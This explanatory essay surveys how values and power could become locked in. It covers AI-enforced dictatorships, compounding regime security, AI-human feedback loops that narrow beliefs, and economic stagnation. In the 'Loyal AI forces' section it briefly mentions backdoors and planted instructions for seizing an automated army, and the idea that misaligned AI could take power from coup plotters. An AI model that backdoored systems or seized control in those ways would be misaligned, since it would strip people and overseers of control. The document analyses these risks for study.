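| New generations think differently | Choosing the values of new people and AIs | The people choosing may disagree |
| Soldiers and officials disobey | AI forces that always follow orders | Someone else may gain control of the AI |
| Foreign powers invade | A single dominant power, or weapons that favour defence | Rivals may catch up, or attackers may regain the advantage |
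| Inventions upset the existing order | Technological maturity | The regime has to survive all the inventions before it |

Immortality could make a dictator's hold on power permanent. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate his personality closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped biological ageing could have a similar, if less extreme, effect.

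The historical record suggests that immortality alone would save few regimes. It could do more to preserve a regime's values, which can change after its leader dies even if the regime survives. Rivals often remove dictators before they die of old age, and Sandberg estimates that an end to ageing would add only four years to the average dictator's rule. It would help a ruler who has already defeated those rivals far more, because death is the main remaining threat. MacAskill adds that immortality would give rulers more reason to protect their power, because they could enjoy it for much longer.

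**Designed successors.** If most future minds are AIs, people will be able to choose what those minds want. With enough technology, parents could probably choose their children's preferences as well. MacAskill therefore thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because someone had designed them to, unlike the many people in *The Handmaid's Tale* who secretly hate the regime. Such a dictatorship would not need to watch its subjects.

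Lock-in could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when old scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it might stop in a society that gave every new mind its current moral views. Adults might also be able to edit their own beliefs, and a religious zealot could choose to become so certain that no evidence would ever change his mind.

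**Loyal AI forces.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that, unlike human supporters, would never change sides. This would probably matter more than a dictator's immortality, because coups have ended more regimes than anything else.

The same forces could also make it easier to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to take over an automated army, including cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and instructions planted by an insider. The culprits could be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the army, or elected leaders who want to stay in office. A company at the technological frontier might also build a new army from scratch. A coup that once needed thousands of soldiers to cooperate, or at least stand aside, might need only a few people with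 the right access.

Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, one participant argues that a human attempt to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would be handing control to the AI and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check. Even a successful coup might therefore leave the plotters without power.

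**A single dominant power.** Foreign armies cannot overthrow a government that has no foreign rivals. MacAskill expects that rapid AI progress would leave one country or alliance far ahead of all others, even if its initial lead were small. This depends on faster-than-exponential growth. If one economy is a year behind another and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of the larger to the smaller stays constant, but it rises if the growth rate keeps increasing.

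Suppose the leader's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*), and a rival follows the same path one year behind. At first, the leader is only 10% ahead. After nine years it has twice the rival's output, and a month before the end of the tenth year it has 13 times as much. No real economy could follow this curve to the end, and once the leader's growth slowed, the rival would begin to catch up. The leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power generation, or build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear.

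**Weapons that favour defence.** Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if none could conquer another. Strategists call a situation "defence-dominant" when holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could become permanent if it still held at technological maturity, when there would be no better way to attack left to invent.

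MacAskill thinks a temporary hold on power could most plausibly become permanent in space, if star systems prove much easier to defend than to attack. The first owners could then keep them as long as they liked, whether they had claimed them on a "finders keepers" basis, bought them at auction or received them under an agreed plan. The decisive period might come early. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

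On Earth, attackers may instead gain the advantage as drones become more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a swarm of drones now costs far less than a defence against it, and they calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. A permanent balance of power seems unlikely while such weapons can be built.

### Lock-in escape velocity

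Much of this technology doesn't exist yet, so a regime would have to stay in power until it did. MacAskill argues that the regime needs only enough security to reach the next source of security. He describes a world government that will very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time it finds a way to make a further 20 years very likely, and it uses those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The phrase recalls "longevity escape velocity", the idea that medicine might someday extend people's lives faster than they age.

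MacAskill doesn't put probabilities on the stages, but an example shows why their length matters. Suppose each stage has a 10% chance of failure, however long it lasts.

| Stages survived | Chance of getting this far | Years in power if each stage is twice as long as the last | Years in power if every stage is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 310 | 50 |
| 10 | 35% | 10,230 | 100 |
| 20 | 12% | 10.5 million | 200 |
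| 50 | 0.5% | 11 quadrillion | 500 |

A regime whose stages keep doubling in length has about a 12% chance of lasting 10 million years, while one with fixed 10-year stages has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 500 years.

The difference comes entirely from the annual risk. A 10% risk over the first decade is about 1% a year, which matches the lowest breakdown rates before the First World War. The 20th doubling stage lasts more than five million years, so a 10% risk over that stage is about one in 50 million a year. To reach escape velocity, a regime has to keep cutting its annual risk roughly in half each time its age doubles. In the premodern states in Scheffer's study, the risk rose for two centuries and then levelled off without falling.

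The result also depends heavily on the risk in each stage. If that risk were 1% instead of 10%, the chance of surviving 20 stages would be 82%. If it were 30%, the chance would be less than 0.1%. Nobody has evidence to show which of these figures is closest for a regime run by AGI.

Literal permanence is harder to achieve. Let *p*<sub>*k*</sub> be the chance that the regime fails in stage *k*, given that it has survived all the earlier stages. Its chance of surviving the first *n* stages is

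(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

If no stage is certain to fail, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero only when the infinite sum *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> + … is finite. For small risks, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the logarithm of the survival chance is roughly minus the total of the risks. If that total grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

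If a regime faces a constant 10% risk of failure in each stage, the risks add up without limit and it will certainly fail someday, even if each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the risks add up to only 20%, and the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk falls more slowly, from 10% to 5% to 3.3% to 2.5% (a half, a third, then a quarter of the original), the regime has about a 69% chance of surviving 20 stages, but it is still certain to fail eventually because the sum of the risks grows without limit.

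Any fixed annual risk, however small, also rules out permanence. Ord estimates the risk of a natural existential disaster at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. Adding that risk to the doubling example would reduce the chance of lasting 10 million years from 12% to less than one in 100,000. A civilisation with many hardened copies of its AI might face a much lower risk, but it would have to keep lowering that risk to last forever.

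Value lock-in doesn't have to last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would count a regime that lasted for millions of years, and even a 12% chance of that would be alarming.

### Whether anyone could start the process now

MacAskill suspects that lock-in escape velocity is already possible, because AGI may arrive within the lifetime of today's governments. He suggests that the American founders may have achieved it. Their constitution has preserved some liberal values for over 250 years in what he calls "modified but recognisable form". If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AGI enforces, the founders will have shaped the distant future in a direction they would have wanted.

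Much depends on what counts as "recognisable". The original constitution protected slavery, and Americans kept much of its structure by changing what it allowed. The founders' influence may last a very long time, but this path-dependence would be much looser than the enforcement of a fixed text.

MacAskill has less trouble showing that rulers would try to lock in their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 to destroy Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In the sixteenth century, Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. These cases are good evidence of motive, which is how MacAskill uses them. But Mary's policy barely outlived her, so the cases also show how often such attempts fail without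 better tools.

In his view, a ruler who has secured power for a short time will nearly always have a reason to hold it a little longer, since power helps with almost any goal. Even a well-meaning government might think it reckless to leave a later fascist takeover possible. Rapid technological change would add a more respectable reason, because widespread surveillance could protect people from homemade bioweapons as well as rulers from revolt.

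### Rivals, insiders and a slower race

Rivals may get the same tools, a problem a reader raised in a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay. If several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values keep competing, natural selection might decide which values survive, and the outcome would be no more settled than the course of evolution.

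MacAskill's essay suggests two ways out of this competition. The rivals might be unable to conquer each other, or they might sign a treaty and build their military and police AIs to obey it. Each side would then have to inspect the other's AIs well enough to be sure they would obey the treaty, which nobody can do today. If attack is easier than defence and inspection doesn't work, the competition continues until someone wins. So rivalry may postpone a lock-in without preventing it, and the eventual winner might be whoever was best at fighting.

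Power struggles inside the regime could be harder to eliminate. An immortal ruler would never need a successor, but most coups remove a ruler who is still alive. Filling the government with copies of the ruler might not help either. Two copies of Stalin would share his personality, including his distrust of colleagues, and each might want to be in charge. Copies would be reliable allies only if they cared more about the cause, or about the original, than about themselves.

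A regime could avoid this by giving the final say to a single AGI whose only goal was to enforce the constitution. The struggle would then shift to when people wrote the constitution and trained the AGI, and to any later chance to change either. A successful plot wouldn't necessarily make society freer, since about half of the regime changes that Geddes and her co-authors counted replaced one autocracy with another.

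Removing foreign rivals might also weaken a regime from within. MacAskill expects worldwide institutions to last longer because they face no outside pressure to change. Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* whether the lack of pressure would make them decay. He points to software and legal codes, which tend to grow more tangled and rigid with age, and to industries with only a few firms, which innovate less.

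One computer model of premodern history fits his worry. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of simulated states collapsed from internal causes, and their neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, yet all of them collapsed from within. The model's main mechanism is that farming societies produce more would-be elites than they have positions for. The result doesn't carry over directly to a government of AIs, which could avoid creating ambitious officials, but it is a reason not to assume that a state with no enemies is safe.

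A sudden lead in AI might never appear. MacAskill puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion" starts within ten years at over one in three. He and Moorhouse note that the total thinking done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as human thinking, so overall research effort would suddenly grow much faster once the two became comparable. They argue that this would probably squeeze a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

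They also admit that progress would be uneven. Mathematics and software could advance quickly, while drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. They cite Marc Andreessen among those who expect AGI soon but no such upheaval. If he is right, rivals would have years to copy each new advance, and a small lead might not grow.

MacAskill's argument would then lose its quickest route to world domination, but some slower ones would remain. A single country could still lock in its own values at home, using loyal AI forces and carefully designed successors. This would affect the whole world only if the country later became dominant or could keep its share of power indefinitely. In the meantime, people in neighbouring countries could still criticise it, trade with it and show its people another way to live.

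## How AI systems and their users could narrow each other's beliefs

A population might settle on a narrow set of beliefs without anyone intending it, because AI systems learn from people who have been learning from AI systems. By contrast, a regime that wants its values to last must have the power to protect them.

Suppose 60% of the people who write online about falling populations believe the decline will be good for future generations. A company trains a chatbot on their writing, and when users ask whether they are right, it gives a mild, well-argued yes. Some undecided users are convinced, partly because they take the answer for the view of an impartial expert. They repeat it in posts and essays, and they give good ratings to answers that agree with it. The company trains its next chatbot on those posts and ratings, where agreement has risen to perhaps 65%, so the new chatbot gives a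 firmer yes. The answer has become firmer because the company counted some of the same opinions twice, even though nobody has learned anything new about population.

### The mathematics of double counting

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that are hard to change. In their formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, they all make new measurements, which are noisy but right on average. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its own measurements with everybody's estimates. The people never talk to each other.

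More confident estimates get more weight, and trust scales that weight. The AI trusts each person to a degree λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person trusts the AI to a degree λ<sub>2</sub>, where 0 means ignoring the other's estimate and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already includes their own estimates.

If everyone reports a confidence of *c*, the AI adds (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>*c* to its own confidence, and each person then adds λ<sub>2</sub> times that. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the echoed confidence by (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually reaches the truth if this factor is 1 or less, and that the chance of this is zero if it is above 1. At a factor of 1.1, an echo grows 117-fold in 50 trips, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady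 rate. Confidence in early errors therefore grows too large for later, accurate measurements to correct.

How easily the threshold is crossed depends largely on whether an AI treats a million similar opinions as a million separate observations. With 100 people and one AI, trust only a little above 0.1 in each direction is enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, and an AI might do the same. If it averaged its users' opinions, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the factor would equal λ<sub>2</sub>, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

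### Simulated people and real conversations

The same team then ran the loop in ordinary language. Each of a hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano was given an opinion from Reddit's Change My View forum on one of four topics, which included population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Another copy played an expert, but its opinions were a summary of theirs. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, the copies began divided, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close to 0.9.

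This setup made convergence likely because the agents all used the same model, had instructions to consult the expert, and received no new evidence about the topics.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and general ones near the root. Two concepts count as very different if the smallest branch containing both is large. A set of messages scores 1 if its concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

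The team expected diversity to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever a new version of GPT, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one.

| Test on value-laden concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 Turbo users | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend at three version switches | Downward at all three |
| Change in individual heavy users after a switch | Downward, but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07) |

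The last test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for identity, language, time and other factors. The team repeated it with five other measures or selections of concepts, and diversity fell each time, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. In those two, each switch was associated with a small drop of about 0.1, apparently in standard deviations.

The dates of version switches are useful because most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend suggests that the switch caused it. But the bend doesn't show that the loop was responsible. A new version might attract different uses or phrase its answers differently, and either could narrow what people type even if the version had learned nothing from earlier users. To isolate the loop, someone would have to compare models trained with and without data from people whom earlier models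 had influenced.

Messages are also an unreliable measure of beliefs, since a person may ask ChatGPT about fewer political subjects without changing their opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised trials, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

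A chatbot that everyone shares could make people's views more alike, while a personal assistant could keep each user close to their own past views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant continually estimates its user's values and pulls the user's values towards that estimate, which is always slightly out of date. The user's values also change through the influence of friends, experience of what works in society, and small random shifts.

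Suppose the values that best suit society change at a steady speed *v*. In the long run, each person trails behind by

*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its estimate, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), people trail by 40 steps' worth of change. Without the assistant's pull, they would trail by 20. A pull of 0.5 would raise this to 120.

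People in this model still change as fast as society does, but later. If their values also shape society's institutions, the delay slows society down too, which the paper calls "double stagnation". The speed of change never reaches zero in the formula, so the model describes slower moral and social change rather than a permanent halt.

The paper's best-known risk, a collapse into a poor consensus, arises instead when people mainly copy one another. If two communities' circumstances call for opposite values, +1 and −1, copying leaves both near 0, which suits neither. Each community would find the values that suit it if people learned mainly from experience. The assistants don't affect this result, because in an unchanging environment each one eventually comes to match its user's values. AI would contribute only indirectly, for example by filtering what people see and so weakening their own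 learning.

Values that a developer sets centrally pull the communities closer together. Tomašev and colleagues represent these values as a fixed "constitution" that every assistant partly follows. Suppose the constitution is at 0, the communities have no contact, and each assistant moves towards the constitution as fast as it learns from its user. With the other settings at their defaults, the communities move from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5. They remain distinct, and would move apart again if the developer dropped the constitution.

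All of these results follow from the equations chosen for the model, and the paper acknowledges its simplifications. In the model, every user has an identical assistant, nobody is born or dies, and society always changes for the better. If norms were shifting against human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values would protect those rights.

### Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

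Most experiments test only half of the loop, the influence of AI on people. A meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, found that people who create with AI produce slightly more similar work, especially when the task is tightly constrained. The effect can be much larger in a single task. In one described in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, people invented toys using a brick and a fan, and 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts.

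Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how the effect grows as more people use the same AI. They collected 50 short stories and 50 scientific hypotheses for each way of working: people alone, AI alone, and several kinds of collaboration. Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final answer, diversity ended slightly below the level for people working alone on stories, but above it on hypotheses.

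If a share *x* of people use the AI, the diversity of the whole group is

(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*B*,

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided answers, *A* the difference between two AI-assisted ones, and *B* the difference between one of each. Suppose *H* is 1, *A* is 0.8 and *B* is 1.1. Diversity then rises to 1.025 when a quarter of people use the AI, but falls to 0.8 when everyone does. An AI can therefore add variety while it is one voice among many and reduce it once it is everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing answers from separate groups, so they didn't observe people choosing whether to use AI.

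This may explain why AI increased the diversity of ideas in some experiments. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people to think of uses for objects such as a tyre after seeing examples from ChatGPT or earlier participants. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, though not more creative ones, and variety grew faster as people built on each other's suggestions. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had people and GPT-4o rewrite a story about a lost key over 25 rounds. Diversity fell in AI-only networks, where the stories drifted towards cosmic themes, but rose in mixed networks, which ended up the most diverse of all.

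Researchers also disagree about which stage of the work causes the narrowing. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that variety shrank when AI supplied the ideas but not when it only polished people's own. Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with more variety when people wrote the final version. The two studies used different tasks, so neither result can be safely generalized.

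Opinions are more relevant to lock-in, but the evidence on them is more limited. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease through networks of 25 positions for eight rounds. The final spread of opinion was 0.45 among people alone, 0.36 on average among AI agents alone, and 0.20 in a mixed network, where statements denying the link disappeared. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and they asked participants what the group would agree with. When they asked AI agents for their own opinions instead, the spread rose from 0.36 to 0.57, so the instructions may account for much of the convergence.

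### What could break the loop

Competing models would help if they gave different answers, but Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different chatbots respond to creative tasks in very similar ways (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*). Training on each other's output could make models even more alike. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, the assistants of two people who never met learned from each other and became more alike than their users. Maintaining variety may therefore take deliberate effort. Nguyen and colleagues got more diversity in most settings by drawing on five models and a range of personas than by using one model. Verdon's argument that societies adapt by trying many things would support such efforts, though here the technology itself threatens variety.

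Fresh human data is a limited remedy. Developers can filter out AI-written text, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that this cannot restore the independence of people whom AI has already influenced. Tracking where opinions came from may work better. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training models to discount reports that trace back to AI. In a test with simulated humans, this cut feedback drift and two measures of error by 65% to 91%. However, the test had a clear record of who influenced whom, which real conversations seldom have.

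It also helps when an AI can check claims against evidence that doesn't depend on its users' opinions, as it can with a proof or a weather forecast. There are fewer such checks for moral and political questions, so the loop is more worrying for values than for most facts.

### Why narrower beliefs can widen again

A fall in diversity becomes lock-in only if something keeps it from reversing. WildChat covers a single year, during which diversity on value-laden subjects rose among users of one of the two model families. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that people's work may stay more alike after they stop using AI, but no experiment has tracked this effect across generations.

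The false beliefs in Qiu and colleagues' model persist only while people trust the AI enough. If that trust fell far enough to bring the factor below 1, old beliefs would lose influence with each pass through the feedback loop, and new measurements would eventually correct them. A few conspicuous errors by a popular chatbot might reduce trust that much.

Convergence can also be an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. On a diversity score, that change would appear as a loss. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish changes of values that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by manipulation or outside pressure. None of these diversity measures captures that distinction.

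The loop could still contribute to a permanent outcome if it accidentally narrowed beliefs just as a society was building an AI-run institution to preserve its values. The institution might then preserve the narrower range of beliefs, and a later loss of trust in chatbots would come too late to widen it.

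## How growth could end without a ban

Accelerationists mostly blame stagnation on rules and the people who write them. But technological progress could also fade without anyone forbidding it. New ideas may become harder to find, and the number of people available to look for them may shrink. Either trend would slow growth but would be much less likely to stop it.

### The great stagnation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, named the slowdown in an e-book, *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the American economy had relied for centuries on "low-hanging fruit". Reason's *Not So Stagnant* lists three kinds: free land, technological breakthroughs, and bright children with little schooling. A country can give away its land only once, and it can't repeat the gain from sending most of its clever children to college. Cowen thought the easy inventions had run short too.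 The publisher's description, which Econlib (2011) quoted, called the result a "technological plateau".

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University supplied the most detailed figures. His paper *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) divided American history since 1891 into four periods by the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour of work.

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Gordon's account |
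|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.36% | The great inventions of 1870–1900 keep paying off |
| 1972–1996 | 1.38% | Their benefits run out |
| 1996–2004 | 2.54% | E-mail, the web and online shopping bring a short revival |
| 2004–2013 | 1.33% | Smartphones and big data bring no visible gain |

Few people felt the drop in productivity growth after 1972 at first, because women were moving into paid work. Output per person equals output per hour times hours per person, and hours per person rose by 0.57% a year between 1972 and 1996, so output per person grew almost as fast as before.

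Gordon thinks digital technology changed fewer parts of life than earlier inventions did, and that its returns are diminishing. As data becomes nearly free, a little more of it is worth almost nothing. He also names four "headwinds": an ageing population that works fewer hours, stalled educational progress, rising inequality and government debt. He forecast that output per person would grow by only 0.9% a year in the 25 to 40 years after 2007, compared with 2% in the century before. At 0.9%, income takes 77 years to double instead of 35. The forecast doesn't depend on innovation slowing any further, because the headwinds account for the rest of the decline in growth. Cochrane (2020), in *Growth and regulation*, finds regulation an appealing alternative explanation but admits that its damage is hard to quantify.

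Neither Cowen nor Gordon predicted a permanent halt. Cowen promised in his subtitle that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better", and Cowen (2021) argued in *The end of our 50-year stagnation* that breakthroughs in science and medicine were bringing the recovery. Gordon called the fall in productivity growth after 1972 "permanent", but he meant that growth would stay slower, not that it would stop. He came closer to the accelerationist fear two years earlier, in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, where he pointed out that there was virtually no growth before 1750, so the last 250 years might be a unique episode in human history. This is a good reason not to take growth for granted, but it doesn't explain what would end it.

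Critics also doubted the diagnosis. A review from the Cato Institute objected that the internet gives people large benefits that government statistics leave out. Gordon replied that the statistics have always missed such gains, including the disappearance of horse manure from city streets when cars replaced horses. An article on VoxEU rejected the metaphor of low-hanging fruit because science also builds taller ladders. It added that each new technology creates problems that call for further inventions, so the supply of useful things to invent doesn't simply shrink.

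### Productivity up to 2026

American productivity growth has since recovered somewhat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 2.1% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and equal to the average since 1947. These figures cover businesses outside farming, while Gordon's cover the whole economy, so they are only roughly comparable.

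A single quarter is a poor guide to productivity growth. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate for three months. Productivity rose 2.1% over the full year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Gordon's bet with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wagered that productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. After the first six and a half years, Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 1.2% for the rest of the decade.

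A win for Brynjolfsson wouldn't prove that technology caused the recovery. Output per hour also rises when firms produce the same amount in fewer hours, as they often do while recovering from a shock. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from CSIS, finds that output grew at about its old pace through 2025 while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.5% a year since 2019. The great stagnation looks less like a plateau than it did in 2014, but these figures don't yet show AI lifting growth above its historical average.

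### Ideas that get harder to find

Even steady growth can hide a problem if sustaining it takes more and more effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a field or an economy divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers once produced 2% growth a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

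According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a country needs about 14 times as many researchers after 50 years to keep growth steady. They also found the same pattern in farming, cancer research and computer chips. Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

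*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reviews possible causes. New researchers have to absorb more knowledge before they can add to it, narrow specialities make it harder to combine distant ideas, and large teams work slowly and avoid risk. The review also lists three objections to the finding. Ideas may be getting easier to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or technologies may have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient.

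Part of the dispute is about what counts as a unit of progress. Suppose a team of plant breeders raises wheat yields from two tonnes per hectare to three, and a team of the same size later raises them from four to five. Both teams added one tonne per hectare, but the first raised yields by 50% and the second by 25%, so by Bloom's measure research productivity has halved. Percentages are the right unit for asking whether exponential growth can continue, but they are a worse guide to whether scientists are accomplishing less.

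Harder ideas alone would never bring progress to a complete stop. In a standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to *N* / *A*<sup>β</sup>, where *N* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. One of Bloom's estimates puts β at about 3. If growth starts at 2% a year and the number of researchers stays constant, technology after *t* years is

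(1 + 0.06*t*)<sup>1/3</sup>

times its present level. That is 1.9 times after a century, 3.9 times after 1,000 years and 8.4 times after 10,000. People living through this would surely call it stagnation. But technology has no ceiling in the model, so by the strict definition it isn't a stagnation lock-in.

### A population that shrinks

Growth has a ceiling if the number of researchers keeps falling. Jones (2022) begins *The End of Economic Growth?* by observing that women in rich countries have too few children to keep the population constant. In the 2019 United Nations figures he used, the average was 1.7 children per woman in both China and the high-income countries, but a stable population requires slightly more than two. Most growth models assume that population stays constant or rises, so Jones asks what they predict if it falls indefinitely.

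His simplest model leaves out the difficulty of finding ideas. A fixed share of people produce ideas, and technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. If the growth rate starts at *g* and the population falls at a rate η, the growth rate after *t* years is *g*e<sup>−η*t*</sup>. Adding up all the growth from now on gives *g*/η, so technology approaches a limit of e<sup>*g*/η</sup> times its present level. If growth starts at 2% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, the limit is e², or about 7.4 times the present level.

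| Years from now | Population compared with today | Growth per year | Technology compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 1.2% | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 37% | 0.74% | 3.5 times |
| 200 | 14% | 0.27% | 5.6 times |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 7.3 times |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 7.4 times |

If the population shrinks by 1% a year forever, all future research will add up to only what today's population would do in 100 years. That leaves only a century's worth of growth at today's rate. Growth would not end in any particular year, because technology would keep getting closer to its limit without reaching it.

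Jones's own example starts with 1% growth, which limits income to 2.7 times its present level. When he accounts for ideas getting harder to find, the limit falls to between 1.6 and 1.9 times. With growth starting at 2%, the same formula gives about 1.9 to 2.5 times, compared with 7.4 in the simple model that leaves this effect out. He calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", where living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes.

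In a fuller version of the model, people choose how many children to have. They have too few from society's point of view, because everyone benefits from the ideas that other people's children will produce. A government could correct this, for example by subsidising parents, but Jones finds that it can wait too long. In his main calibration, the best policy leads back to lasting growth if society adopts it while technology is still growing by 1% or even 0.25% a year. Once growth has fallen below 0.1%, the best policy itself leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge for each person that the extra ideas from a larger population are worth too little to justify reversing the decline.

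This is close to a stagnation lock-in, and it needs no treaty or inspectors. People could still choose to have larger families, but neither parents nor a well-meaning government would want to bring about enough births. Some of the value lock-ins that worry MacAskill most work the same way.

The model is a warning about one mechanism, and Jones says it isn't a forecast. It assumes that fertility stays low for centuries in every group that matters. If some communities kept having large families and their children did the same, they would make up a growing share of each generation until the total population rose again. Medicine might also reduce death rates to almost zero. The simple version leaves out that a shrinking society can put a larger share of its people into research, but this can only postpone the limit, since the share can't exceed 100%.

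### Why a long halt worries a longtermist

MacAskill gives stagnation a chapter in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), mainly because a society could stop inventing after it had learned to make terrible weapons but before it had learned to defend against them. It would then live with that danger for as long as the stagnation lasted. He compares such a society to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who is safe only at the top and will eventually tire and fall if they stay still. Robin Hanson rejects the book's account of value lock-in, but in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he agrees that preventing stagnation, like preventing extinction or collapse, deserves a lot of effort.

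The danger of a halt depends on the hazard rate. At Ord's estimate for natural disasters, 1 in 10,000 per century, a halt of 10,000 years would bring only about a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe. If human technology added a risk of 1% per century, the chance over the same period would be about 63%. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on human-made risks persisting after progress stops, and it is strongest for a long halt. Over a single century, a 1% risk might be smaller than the risk from new weapons that continued progress would bring.

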